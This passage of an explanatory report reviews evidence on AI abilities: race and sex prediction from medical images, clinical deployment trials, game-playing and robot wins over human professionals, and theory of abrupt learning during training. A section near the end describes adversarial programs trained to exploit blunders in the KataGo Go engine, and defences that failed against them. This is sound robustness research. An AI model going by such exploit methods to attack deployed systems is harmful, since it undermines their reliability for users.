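The human comparison is much weaker than for the retina, because the team did not report giving radiologists the same test. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, called the task impossible for human experts. The published paper says only that experts generally do not believe it can be done. That belief is probably right, since radiologists look at thousands of X-rays and had not reported the pattern. But they had no reason to practise, and ophthalmologists improved within 15 minutes once someone told them where to look.

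The early version also describes an experiment that the retinal studies lack. The team took a network trained only to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze its internal features, and trained a new final layer to predict race from them. The AUCs ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. A network can thus contain much of the information needed to make a distinction that nobody trained it to make, and its disease-detection scores would not show this.

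To find out where the signal came from, Gichoya and colleagues gave programs the obvious clues on their own, or removed them from the images:

| What the program had to work with | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas, such as bone, dulled | 0.94–0.96 |
| Chest X-rays, after training on groups with equal rates of disease | 0.75 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build, without an image | 0.64–0.65 |
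| Diagnoses, without an image | at most 0.61 |
| Breast density and age, without an image | 0.61 |
| Body-mass index, without an image | 0.55 |

No single clue predicts race nearly as well as the full X-ray, and combining several does little better. The second row deserves more attention than the paper gives it. Equalising disease between the groups cut the AUC to 0.75, which might mean that disease supplies part of the signal. Balancing the groups may also have left fewer images to train on, which would itself lower the score. A network could still predict race with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.95 among patients whose X-rays had no recorded findings, which is evidence against the disease explanation.

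The signal also remained detectable in heavily degraded images. Performance was above chance even when the team shrank an X-ray to four by four pixels. It stayed high after a filter removed all the broad shapes, leaving a picture that the team's radiologists could not recognise as an X-ray. No single region was essential. When Banerjee and colleagues blanked out each ninth of the image in turn, the AUC for White patients against all others stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. When they trained on one ninth alone, it ranged from 0.60 to 0.88, depending on which ninth they used.

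### Scanners, hospitals and other incidental cues

A network can pick up misleading cues from medical images, as ViT-3B seems to have done from ImageNet's pictures of dishes. If one hospital treats more Black patients than another and uses a different scanner, a network trained to predict race can learn to recognise the scanner. It would then score well on new images from the same two hospitals without having learned anything about the patients.

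This has happened in medicine on a large scale. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many networks that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and colleagues audited such networks in 2021. According to a summary in slides on the National Academies website, the networks had relied partly on medical devices in the picture and on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Models from six published papers, and hundreds of related models, had learned shortcuts of this kind, according to the same slides.

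For predicting sex from retinal photographs, the evidence against an incidental cue is strong. UK Biobank photographed everyone with one model of camera, so differences between camera models cannot explain the result there. The vessel differences that the Canadian team found can be measured without a network and appeared in two separate groups of patients. People could also learn to use them. The size of the effect is less certain. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) objected that nobody had yet replicated the AUC of 0.97. Both of Poplin's test sets also came from the same two sources as the training photographs. Korot's network was right 86.5% of the time on UK Biobank photographs and 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. This drop of eight points suggests that it had learned some features specific to the original collection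 along with real anatomy.

It is less clear what networks use to identify race. The chest X-ray networks lost only a few points when tested at other hospitals, where a cue peculiar to the first hospital should have stopped working. They also kept working when Gichoya and colleagues restricted the images to one hospital or one machine, and blanking out the corners, where side markers often appear, made almost no difference. These results make it unlikely that the networks rely simply on differences between scanners. They could still be combining many small cues, or detecting some difference in how American hospitals in general take X-rays of different groups. The team accepts that a combination of factors could explain part of the result.

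Other results suggest that networks predict race from indirect cues. Jabbour and colleagues, using chest X-rays from 1,296 patients, got an AUC for race of only 0.66, with a margin of error from 0.54 to 0.79. Gichoya's team suspects that the difference comes from how Jabbour's network was trained, but could not get the images to check. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks using ultrasound videos of the heart predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but predicted race less accurately and generalized poorly when doing so. In those experiments, the networks seemed to predict race from other traits that differ on average between the groups.

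Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that programs can also learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. This fits an explanation based on differences in health, in care, or in how well the measuring devices work for different patients.

The two discoveries support claims of different strength. Networks can distinguish male from female retinas partly by anatomy that people can now see and measure. They can also reliably predict recorded race from chest X-rays at several American hospitals, but nobody has identified the features responsible. The second ability matters to anyone auditing a network, whatever its source, because the network could use race in its diagnoses without any radiologist noticing.

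### From test sets to clinics

Reader studies usually leave out images that are too poor to judge. Gulshan's team excluded 1,158 of the 9,946 eligible American photographs for this reason, nearly 12%. A clinic still has to decide what to do with these patients. When the team counted poor photographs as needing referral, specificity at the high-sensitivity setting fell from 93.4% to 84.0%.

The problem proved worse in Thailand, where Google tried a retinopathy system in 11 clinics. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system and interviewed them. It rejected 21% of the first 1,838 photographs. Many nurses worked in rooms they could not darken properly, which made the photographs dim or blurred. Patients whose photographs were rejected could be told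 to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. These problems affect how much patients benefit from the network's accuracy, although they do not lower its AUC.

Breast screening has produced much better evidence, from a randomised trial called MASAI. It involved 105,934 Swedish women aged 40 to 74, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, a commercial program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University, which led the trial, explains.

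ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* summarises early results, in which AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers without more false positives and reduced reading work by 44%. But finding more cancers at screening can be misleading, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A better test is whether fewer women are later diagnosed with cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) therefore counted interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

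The group with AI support had 12% fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% with two radiologists, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*.

The percentages are consistent with each other. In the comparison group, a sensitivity of 73.8% means that screening found 738 of every 1,000 cancers and missed 262. Raising the first number by 29% and cutting the second by 12% gives 952 and 231, or a sensitivity of 80.5%. If the number of missed cancers had not changed, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from extra cancers found at screening, whose benefit is harder to judge, and about one-third from fewer interval cancers.

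The 12% also needs caution because MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed mainly to show that the new method was not worse by more than a set margin. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, calls the number of interval cancers in the two groups "comparable". The drops in particular kinds of interval cancer are more encouraging. AusDoc reports 21% fewer large tumours and 27% fewer cancers of subtypes other than luminal A, generally the least aggressive subtype.

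In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the program was used mainly to decide which ones needed a second radiologist. The trial therefore did not test whether the program reads mammograms better than a radiologist. A program that reads them less well could still be useful in that role if it seldom gave a low score to a mammogram that one radiologist would miss and a second would catch.

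## Matches against professional players

Games avoid one weakness of the medical studies because the rules determine the winner without anyone having to agree on a diagnosis. Programs have beaten leading players at chess, Go, poker, Stratego and several video games, and in 2026 a robot beat professionals at table tennis. Conditions varied widely, and some of the most famous winning programs did not use neural networks.

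### Search, evaluation and the first networks

Most board game programs have two main parts. A search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and an evaluation function scores the positions it reaches. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. In minimax, the traditional search method, the program assumes that the opponent will always find the strongest reply, and picks the move that gives the best result against that reply.

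Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without a neural network. Its engineers built the evaluation function by hand with help from chess masters, and its chips examined around 200 million positions a second. Libratus, which beat four poker professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017, also had no neural network. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way* that it made "overbets", unusually large bets that top players did not use at the time. A surprising new strategy is therefore not evidence that a neural network found it.

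TD-Gammon did use a neural network, several years before Deep Blue's win. Gerald Tesauro of IBM built it in the early 1990s to play backgammon, and it learned through self-play. The network estimated how likely a position was to win. After each move, training shifted the previous estimate slightly towards the new one. In simplified form, with *V* as the estimate and *α* as a small step size,

*V*(old position) ← *V*(old position) + *α* × [*V*(new position) − *V*(old position)].

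At the end of a game, the actual result replaced the new estimate. Over many games, information about winning passed from final positions back to earlier ones.

TD-Gammon came close to the best human players over three versions. The first lost to experts by 13 points over 51 games, the second by 7 over 38, and the third by 1 over 40 after 1.5 million games of self-play. The opponents changed and dice add a lot of luck, so these results are only a rough measure of strength. They are consistent with gradual improvement toward the human level but do not show that TD-Gammon passed it.

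### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player often has more than 200 legal moves, and nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function by hand. From 2006, programmers used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many partly random games from a position and averages the results. Plaat recounts that this made Go programs much stronger, but they then stalled around the level of a strong amateur.

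DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, combined this kind of search with neural networks in AlphaGo. It trained them in three stages:

1. A policy network learned to propose moves. It trained on about 30 million positions from human games played online, and learned to predict the next human move correctly 57% of the time.
2. A copy of the policy network improved through self-play, as training made the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. The new version beat the original in more than 80% of games.
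3. A value network learned to judge positions. The improved policy network played 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winner from one position in each. Using only one position per game made it harder for the network to memorise games.

During a match, AlphaGo explored possible continuations thousands of times before each move. Each exploration started from the current position and repeatedly followed the move with the highest value of

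*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average result so far after that move, *P* is the probability the policy network gave it, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the total number of tries across all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant.

Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. Move A has a *P* of 0.5 and an average result of 0.55 from 80 tries, so it scores 0.61. Move B has a *P* of 0.1 and a result of 0.50 from one try, but it scores 1.00 because the search has hardly examined it. The search therefore tries B next. If B keeps averaging 0.50, its score falls below A's after nine tries in total, and the search goes back to A.

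When an exploration reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played to the end. It used this average to update *Q* for every move along the path. After all the explorations, it played the move it had tried most often.

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. The usually reported 5–0 score excludes five informal games with less thinking time, of which Fan won two. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1, with two hours of thinking time per player. DeepMind later rated this version about 600 Elo points above the one that had played Fan, so Fan and Lee played quite different programs. A later version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in May 2017.

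In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played Move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn to use the third or fourth. In an account reproduced by Dharna and colleagues, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says the move shocked Go players so much that some thought the operator had made a mistake.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, started with random weights and saw no human games. One network did both jobs, producing a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. Training repeated a loop:

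1. The program played itself, searching 1,600 continuations before each move. It no longer played quick games to the end, and relied on the network's judgement of each position.
2. It recorded how often the search had tried each move. These frequencies were usually a better guide to good moves than the network's own probabilities, because the search had checked what followed.
3. Training adjusted the network so that its probabilities moved towards those frequencies and its predictions towards the actual results.
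4. The improved network guided the next round of searches.

The error that training tried to reduce was, apart from a small penalty on large weights,

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

where *z* is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), *v* is the predicted result, *π* is the share of the search's tries that went to a move, and *p* is the network's probability for that move. The sum runs over all moves. The network learned to reproduce in one step what had previously taken a search, and the next search started from that better guess.

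After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days. Silver says AlphaGo Zero discovered the corner patterns that people had developed over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. A single training run therefore went from below the level of any beginner through the whole range of human skill.

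The program's strength still depended heavily on search. DeepMind rated the version trained for 40 days at 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without it. The lower rating is slightly below that of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan. Whether the network overtook people at Go therefore depends on how long the program is allowed to search.

### Reaction speed and interface in video games

In real-time video games, all players act at once, so a program can win through faster or more precise control as well as better strategy. The two best-known systems both led to arguments about this.

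OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. It learned by playing against current and past versions of itself, with extra rewards that its designers chose for partial progress (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*). It lost two exhibition games to professional teams in August 2018, then beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. In a public trial that month, it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games. In the OG match, the teams could choose from only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters, and the organisers removed some items and abilities. OpenAI Five took about a fifth of a second to react, roughly as long as a person, but it received exact positions and health values as numbers, while a person has to find them on a screen.

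AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the war game StarCraft II, trained in a league of programs, some of which were trained to find weaknesses in the others. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. The matches used one map and one of the game's three races, which was not TLO's usual one. AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. Its average rate of actions was lower than a professional's, but critics objected that in battles it produced short bursts of actions too fast for any human. In January 2019, a new version that had to use the camera lost its only game against MaNa.

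DeepMind then capped AlphaStar's rate of actions, kept its view limited to the game camera, and entered it anonymously on the public ladder, where it played all three races. It ranked above 99.8% of active players, but some still ranked higher.

Generals.io avoids most of the dispute because each player can make only one move every half second. Two players spread their armies over a grid and try to capture each other's base, seeing only the squares next to their own territory. Straka and colleagues trained a network for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward that depended only on whether it won or lost. A network that starts by playing at random almost never captures a distant base, so they first trained it with the bases two to six squares apart, then moved them to the normal distance in later stages.

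The finished network then played on the game's public ladder for two months without further training. It came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, counting a few games played after the two months.

### Stratego and hidden pieces

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. A bluff stops working once the opponent expects it, so a good program has to play partly at random. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) described DeepNash, a program that learned through self-play and did no search, because the more than 10³³ possible arrangements made existing methods impractical. Google DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash had reached the all-time top three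 on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, found a way to search. Their program, Ataraxos, has a network that proposes moves and judges positions, and a second network that guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move it does the following:

1. It generates many plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces.
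2. It tries each candidate move against these arrangements and plays up to 40 moves ahead, using its own network for both sides.
3. It averages its judgements of the positions it reaches, raises the probability of the better moves, and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

Self-play can cycle in such games, with each new strategy beating the last one but losing to an older one. The researchers prevented this by limiting the size of each training update and keeping the moves fairly random at first. They reduced both the update size and the randomness as training went on.

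Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The conditions favoured Niemeijer. The games took place over three weeks, so he could prepare between them. He knew the program would not adapt to him, and he earned extra money for wins and draws. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

Training the Stratego program cost less than $8,000, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026). The researchers estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at current prices. Since spending on training fell several-hundredfold, better methods account for the advance in Stratego. A program using the same techniques won all four 50-game series against top players of Barrage, a faster version with eight pieces a side. In Fog of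 War chess, where players cannot see most enemy pieces, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro as the first superhuman program and credit advances in search.

### Racing drones and table tennis

In drone racing, human pilots steer by watching video from a camera on the drone. According to *MonoRace* (2026), an autonomous system called Swift was the first to beat champion-level pilots, in 2022. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three pilots on one indoor track. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology with a single onboard camera beat human champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi.

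Racing against several opponents at once is harder. *On Your Own* (2025) still listed safe races between people and several autonomous drones as an open problem. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such races, in which the autonomous drones started after a random delay of 50 to 250 milliseconds to imitate human reaction time. The human pilot already knew the track and had two hours of practice. But a motion-capture system gave the drones their own positions and those of their opponents, so the races tested control and tactics much more than vision.

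Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, has the clearest record of improvement against professionals. Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players* explains that the players Sony classed as "elite" had trained for over ten years, while the professionals made their living from the sport.

| Date | Opponents | Matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Five elite players | 3 of 5 |
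| April 2025 | Two professionals | 0 of 2 |
| December 2025 | Two elite players and two professionals | 3 of 4 |
| Spring 2026 | Nine professionals | 8 of 9 |

SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* reports the 2025 results and adds that Ace won only one of seven games against the first two professionals. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2026 result. The people Ace beat that spring included Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist whose highest world ranking was fifth.

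Ace went from losing to professionals to usually beating them in about a year. Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, said that between April and December 2025 Ace learned to hit the ball as hard and with as much spin as its opponents, according to Clubic's *Sony montre que l'IA peut désormais rivaliser avec l'humain dans le réel*. Its serves also improved. *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (2026) reports that Ace won between 51.5% and 58.7% of points on its own serve in April 2026, compared with about 53% for professionals in earlier analyses of elite matches.

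Licensed umpires ran the matches under the sport's international rules, with some changes. For safety, players could not swap ends or reach into the opponent's side. Ace served with one arm, which the rules allow for players with a disability, and a machine supplied the ball. More importantly, Ace tracks the ball with nine cameras around the court, with a perception delay of 10.2 milliseconds, according to Clubic. The ball often takes less than a quarter of a second to travel between players, so this is a large advantage over human eyes.

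### What a win establishes

The weaker side can easily win a short match, so the table below shows how much evidence each result provides. It leaves out draws and treats the games in each match as independent. The third column gives the chance that a player exactly as strong as the opponent would do at least this well. The last column gives the lowest long-run share of wins consistent with the result at 95% confidence.

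| Match | Wins–losses | Chance for an equal player | Lowest consistent win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v. Kasparov, 1997 | 2–1 | 50% | 14% |
| AlphaGo v. Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 19% | 34% |
| AlphaGo v. Ke Jie | 3–0 | 13% | 37% |
| AlphaGo v. Fan Hui | 5–0 | 3% | 55% |
| Ataraxos v. Pim Niemeijer | 15–1 | 0.03% | 74% |
| Generals.io agent v. second human | 32–18 | 3% | 51% |
| Generals.io agent v. first human | 189–67 | effectively zero | 68% |

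These numbers alone do not show that AlphaGo was a better player than Lee. Much stronger evidence came around New Year 2017, when an updated version won all 60 of its online games against professionals. That record is consistent with a win rate of at least 95%, though the games were fast, which suits a program.

The Generals.io agent's 50 games against the second human provide about as much evidence as AlphaGo's five games against Fan, because the margin was much smaller. Its 256 games against the first human leave almost no doubt about which player was stronger. He also had plenty of chances to find a weakness in an opponent that never changed, and he still lost nearly three-quarters of the games.

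A ladder record covers more opponents than a match, but it can seem like stronger evidence than it is. Straka and colleagues warn against counting ten weekly first places as ten separate tests, because they form one continuous record. Many of the 1,147 games were also against much weaker players. The agent won 82.5% of its games overall, but 69.6% against players rated 100 or higher on the site's scale.

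They also recalculated everyone's ratings from all 173,776 ranked games of those two months. The agent came first by every method, but with varying certainty. The chance that someone else was at least as strong was 0.3% using an Elo rating that reflects roughly a player's last 40 games, and 25% using one that reflects only about the last ten, because luck has a much larger effect over so few games.

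Ace won 8 of its 9 matches, each against a different professional, so its record measures its strength against professionals as a group. A player equal to these opponents would win at least 8 of 9 matches about 2% of the time, so Ace is probably better than a typical professional of the kind it faced. The result does not show that Ace could beat the best player in the world, so it is too early to call it superhuman.

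### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

The opponents in all these results were trying to play well. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, instead trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These attackers won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, and did not play Go well in general. The same approach worked on other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

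Under the Elo formula, a 97% score implies that the attacker is about 600 points stronger than KataGo, which makes no sense as a measure of skill at Go. The formula uses a single rating for each player to predict the result of every pairing. This works reasonably well among players with similar approaches but fails badly here.

Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained against the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, alternating many rounds of attack and defence, and changing the network's design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the original one.

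One likely reason is that self-play gives a program little practice in positions that neither side tends to reach. KataGo could therefore become far stronger than people in ordinary games and still misjudge a type of position that people can understand. Ataraxos may have a similar weakness, since Niemeijer's three weeks of preparation were a much milder test than the attack on KataGo, whose attackers could learn from a huge number of training games.

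### Superhuman play and perfect play

In most games, nobody can count a superhuman program's mistakes because nobody knows the best move. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used Connect Four and Chomp, two games in which an exact solver can find the best move. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses.

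They trained programs with the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's extension of AlphaGo Zero to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Each program then played 60 games against itself while the solver checked the moves:

| Game | Games without a mistake | Moves that matched the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 0 of 60 | 78.5% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 board | 0 of 60 | 60.9% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 board | 0 of 60 | 47.4% |

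On square Chomp boards, by contrast, the program matched the solver on every winning turn in the games that Kong and colleagues examined. This may be because square boards have a simple winning method. The first player leaves only the top row and left column, then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other side. No such method works on non-square boards, where the programs often gave up a winning position on the first move.

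Kong and colleagues then added the solver's best moves to the training. The program then played perfectly in all 60 games on the 10 × 11 board and in 34 of 60 on the 9 × 10 board. The network could therefore represent perfect play on the larger board, but had not learned it through self-play. In Connect Four, the extra training raised the match rate only to 84.9%, and the program still made mistakes in every game.

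These figures may overstate how badly the Connect Four programs played. The solver gives higher scores to faster wins, so a slower winning move can count as a mistake even if it doesn't change the result. Programs with more training might play better. But a player who gives up a winning position on the first move can still win most games if its opponents make more mistakes.

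## Training experiments and theory: why new distinctions can arrive abruptly

On one Chomp board, the network that Kong and colleagues trained could represent perfect play but did not learn it through self-play. What a network learns therefore depends on how its training proceeds. Match results are little help for studying this because they compare finished programs. Researchers have instead studied training directly, by solving the equations that describe learning in very simple networks and by looking inside networks during training to see what changed before the score did.

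### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived exact learning curves for a network that predicts the properties of living things. Their smallest example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network receives one item at a time and predicts properties such as whether it can move or fly. It has two layers of weights, and its units are linear, meaning that each one outputs the weighted sum of its inputs.

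A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the table of items and properties into independent distinctions. Each distinction has a strength, *s*, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. Animal or plant is a stronger distinction than bird or fish, because it explains more of the properties. Suppose that all four items grow, both animals move, both plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own. Animal or plant then has a strength of about 1.7, compared with 1 for bird or fish and 1 for tree or flower. (What all four have in common is stronger still, at about 2.6.)

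As training goes on, the network picks up each distinction along the curve

*a*(*t*) = *s* e^(2*st*/*τ*) / (e^(2*st*/*τ*) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀).

Here *a*(*t*) is how strongly the network's answers reflect the distinction after *t* passes through the data. It starts at a small value *a*₀, which depends on the random initial weights, and ends at *s*. The constant *τ* sets the time scale and is larger when each training step changes the weights less.

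The curve is S-shaped because the network has two layers. Training adjusts each layer in proportion to the weights in the other, so neither changes much while both sets of weights are tiny. The curve's slope at any moment is (2/*τ*) × *a* × (*s* − *a*), which is close to zero when the network has learned almost nothing and again when it has almost finished.

If *a*₀ equals some small number *ε*, the distinction comes within *ε* of its full strength at about

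*t* = (*τ*/*s*) ln(*s*/*ε*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *ε* = 0.001, the two formulas give these times:

| Strength *s* | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned | Within 0.001 of *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4*τ* | 1.9*τ* | 2.4*τ* | 3.8*τ* |
| 1 | 2.4*τ* | 3.5*τ* | 4.6*τ* | 6.9*τ* |
| 0.5 | 4.0*τ* | 6.2*τ* | 8.4*τ* | 12.4*τ* |

At time 3*τ*, the network has learned 99% of a distinction with strength 2 and only 4% of one with strength 0.5. Someone who tested it then might conclude that it could not learn the weaker distinction.

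The length of the plateau also depends on the initial weights. If *a*₀ is a thousand times smaller, a distinction of strength 1 takes 5.8*τ* instead of 2.4*τ* to reach 10%, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2*τ*. An experimenter can therefore make the same learning look more abrupt by starting with smaller weights.

A network with a single layer of weights has no plateau. Apart from a decaying trace of its starting value, its learning curve is *s*(1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*)), which rises fastest at the start. For every distinction, strong or weak, the curve reaches half its final value after about 0.7*τ*. A linear network with two layers can compute only what a single layer can, so the plateau comes entirely from how the deeper network learns.

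A network's answer about a single property can also get worse before it gets better. In the example with growing and roots, the network's answer to whether a salmon can fly should end at 0. Learning what all four items have in common raises it to 0.25, because one of the four can fly. Learning to tell animals from plants raises it to 0.5, because one of the two animals can fly. It returns to 0 only when the network learns to tell birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues found the same rise and fall in their own example and compared it to false beliefs that children hold for a while, such as that worms have bones.

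They also found a threshold that depends on the data instead of on training time. They hid categories in a large, noisy table and worked out when a network can find them. A category's coherence is

*C* = [(*p* − *q*)² / (*q*(1 − *q*))] × *K*ₒ*K*f / √(*N*ₒ*N*f),

where *p* is the chance that a member has one of the category's typical properties and *q* is the chance of a property turning up elsewhere. The category has *K*ₒ items and *K*f properties, out of *N*ₒ and *N*f in the whole table. The network learns nothing about a category with a coherence of 1 or less. Take a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with *p* at 0.4 and *q* at 0.1. A category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network partly learns it. A category of 35 items and 35 properties has a coherence of 0.97, so the network misses it completely. Slightly richer data can thus make a category learnable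 for the first time, although performance then improves gradually as coherence rises.

These results rely on the strong assumptions that the units are linear, the initial weights and training steps are small, and the inputs are uncorrelated, so no two items look alike to the network at the start. Practical networks have nonlinear units, and photographs of two similar terriers would be correlated. The theory also covers only items in the training data, so it does not cover a canary the network has not seen before.

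Saxe and colleagues argued that the pattern carries over to nonlinear networks by comparing their solution with an older simulation of one. That network separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The order matches their solution, but the comparison does not test the predicted times. The vision-language models that told birds from other animals almost perfectly but struggled with species also fit this order. However, those models were scored after training, so their scores do not show when they learned each distinction.

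### Parity, where partial progress earns no credit

Nonlinear networks show much sharper plateaus on parity problems. Each example is a string of *n* bits, and the answer depends on whether an even or odd number of *k* particular bits are switched on. The network has to learn which bits count. If three of 50 bits count, there are 19,600 possible trios, and only the right one helps predict the answer. A guess based on two of the right bits and one wrong bit is no better than a coin toss.

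In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on this problem, mostly with new random examples at every step so there was nothing to memorise. In most cases the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly. They proved that, for one simplified design, almost all of the training time passes before the error drops to 49%, if *n* is large and at least three bits affect the answer.

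Several results suggest that the network does not simply search at random until it happens to find the right bits. In a million runs, no network finished much earlier than usual, whereas a random search would sometimes succeed in its first few tries. The time a network needed depended heavily on its initial weights and very little on which random examples it saw. Beyond a certain size, widening the network no longer sped up learning, even though a much wider network would give a random search many more tries at once.

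Training instead strengthens the right weights gradually. Each batch of examples pushes the weights in mostly random directions, with a slight bias towards the relevant bits. The random pushes partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the total bias grows in direct proportion to the number of steps. If a typical random push is 100 times as large as the bias, the two totals are equal after 10,000 steps, and after a million steps the total bias is ten times as large. The error starts to fall visibly only once the weights on the relevant bits have outgrown all the others.

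Barak and colleagues tracked this hidden progress with several measures. They plotted the weights on the bits that determine the answer, which grew during the plateau, but making that plot requires already knowing which bits those are. Their "Fourier gap", which compares how strongly training pushes the weights on those bits and on the others, has the same limitation.

They also recorded the largest change in any single weight since the start of training, which can be measured during the plateau without knowing the answer. It grew in a clearly different way when the network trained on meaningless labels. However, it is a weak warning of the coming jump. The researchers picked it because their theory of parity suggested that it would grow, and they did not work out what value it would have when the error fell. Weights also change in any network that is learning something, so this measure does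 not indicate what the network will soon be able to do.

Their definition of a progress measure is also very broad. It covers any quantity, calculated from the state of the training run, that helps predict how much longer the run will take. The number of trios checked so far would qualify, even for a program that checks all 19,600 in a fixed order.

Networks can learn parity without a plateau. In some very wide networks whose units raise their input to the power *k*, the error fell steadily from the start, especially with large batches of examples. Networks of the same width with more standard units still had a plateau. Whether the ability seems to arrive suddenly therefore depends partly on the choice of unit, which is unrelated to the difficulty of the problem.

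Progress on parity is harder to forecast than progress on Asirra, where accuracy on single photographs showed progress that the pass rate did not. For most networks that learn parity, finer scoring hardly helps, because the loss, a continuous measure of how far the outputs are from the right answers, stays almost as flat as the error rate.

### Grokking, or learning the rule after the examples

When Barak's team trained networks repeatedly on a limited set of examples, some memorised the set first and learned the rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues had named this delayed learning grokking in *Grokking* (2022), where they trained small networks on simple, artificially generated problems. Accuracy on examples outside the training set could rise from chance to perfect long after a network had learned its training examples. Networks given fewer examples needed more training to reach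 that accuracy.

The best-understood case is modular addition, which works like a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart small networks that had learned to add in this way and worked out the full method. The networks turn each number into a rotation around a circle and combine the rotations, using identities such as

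cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

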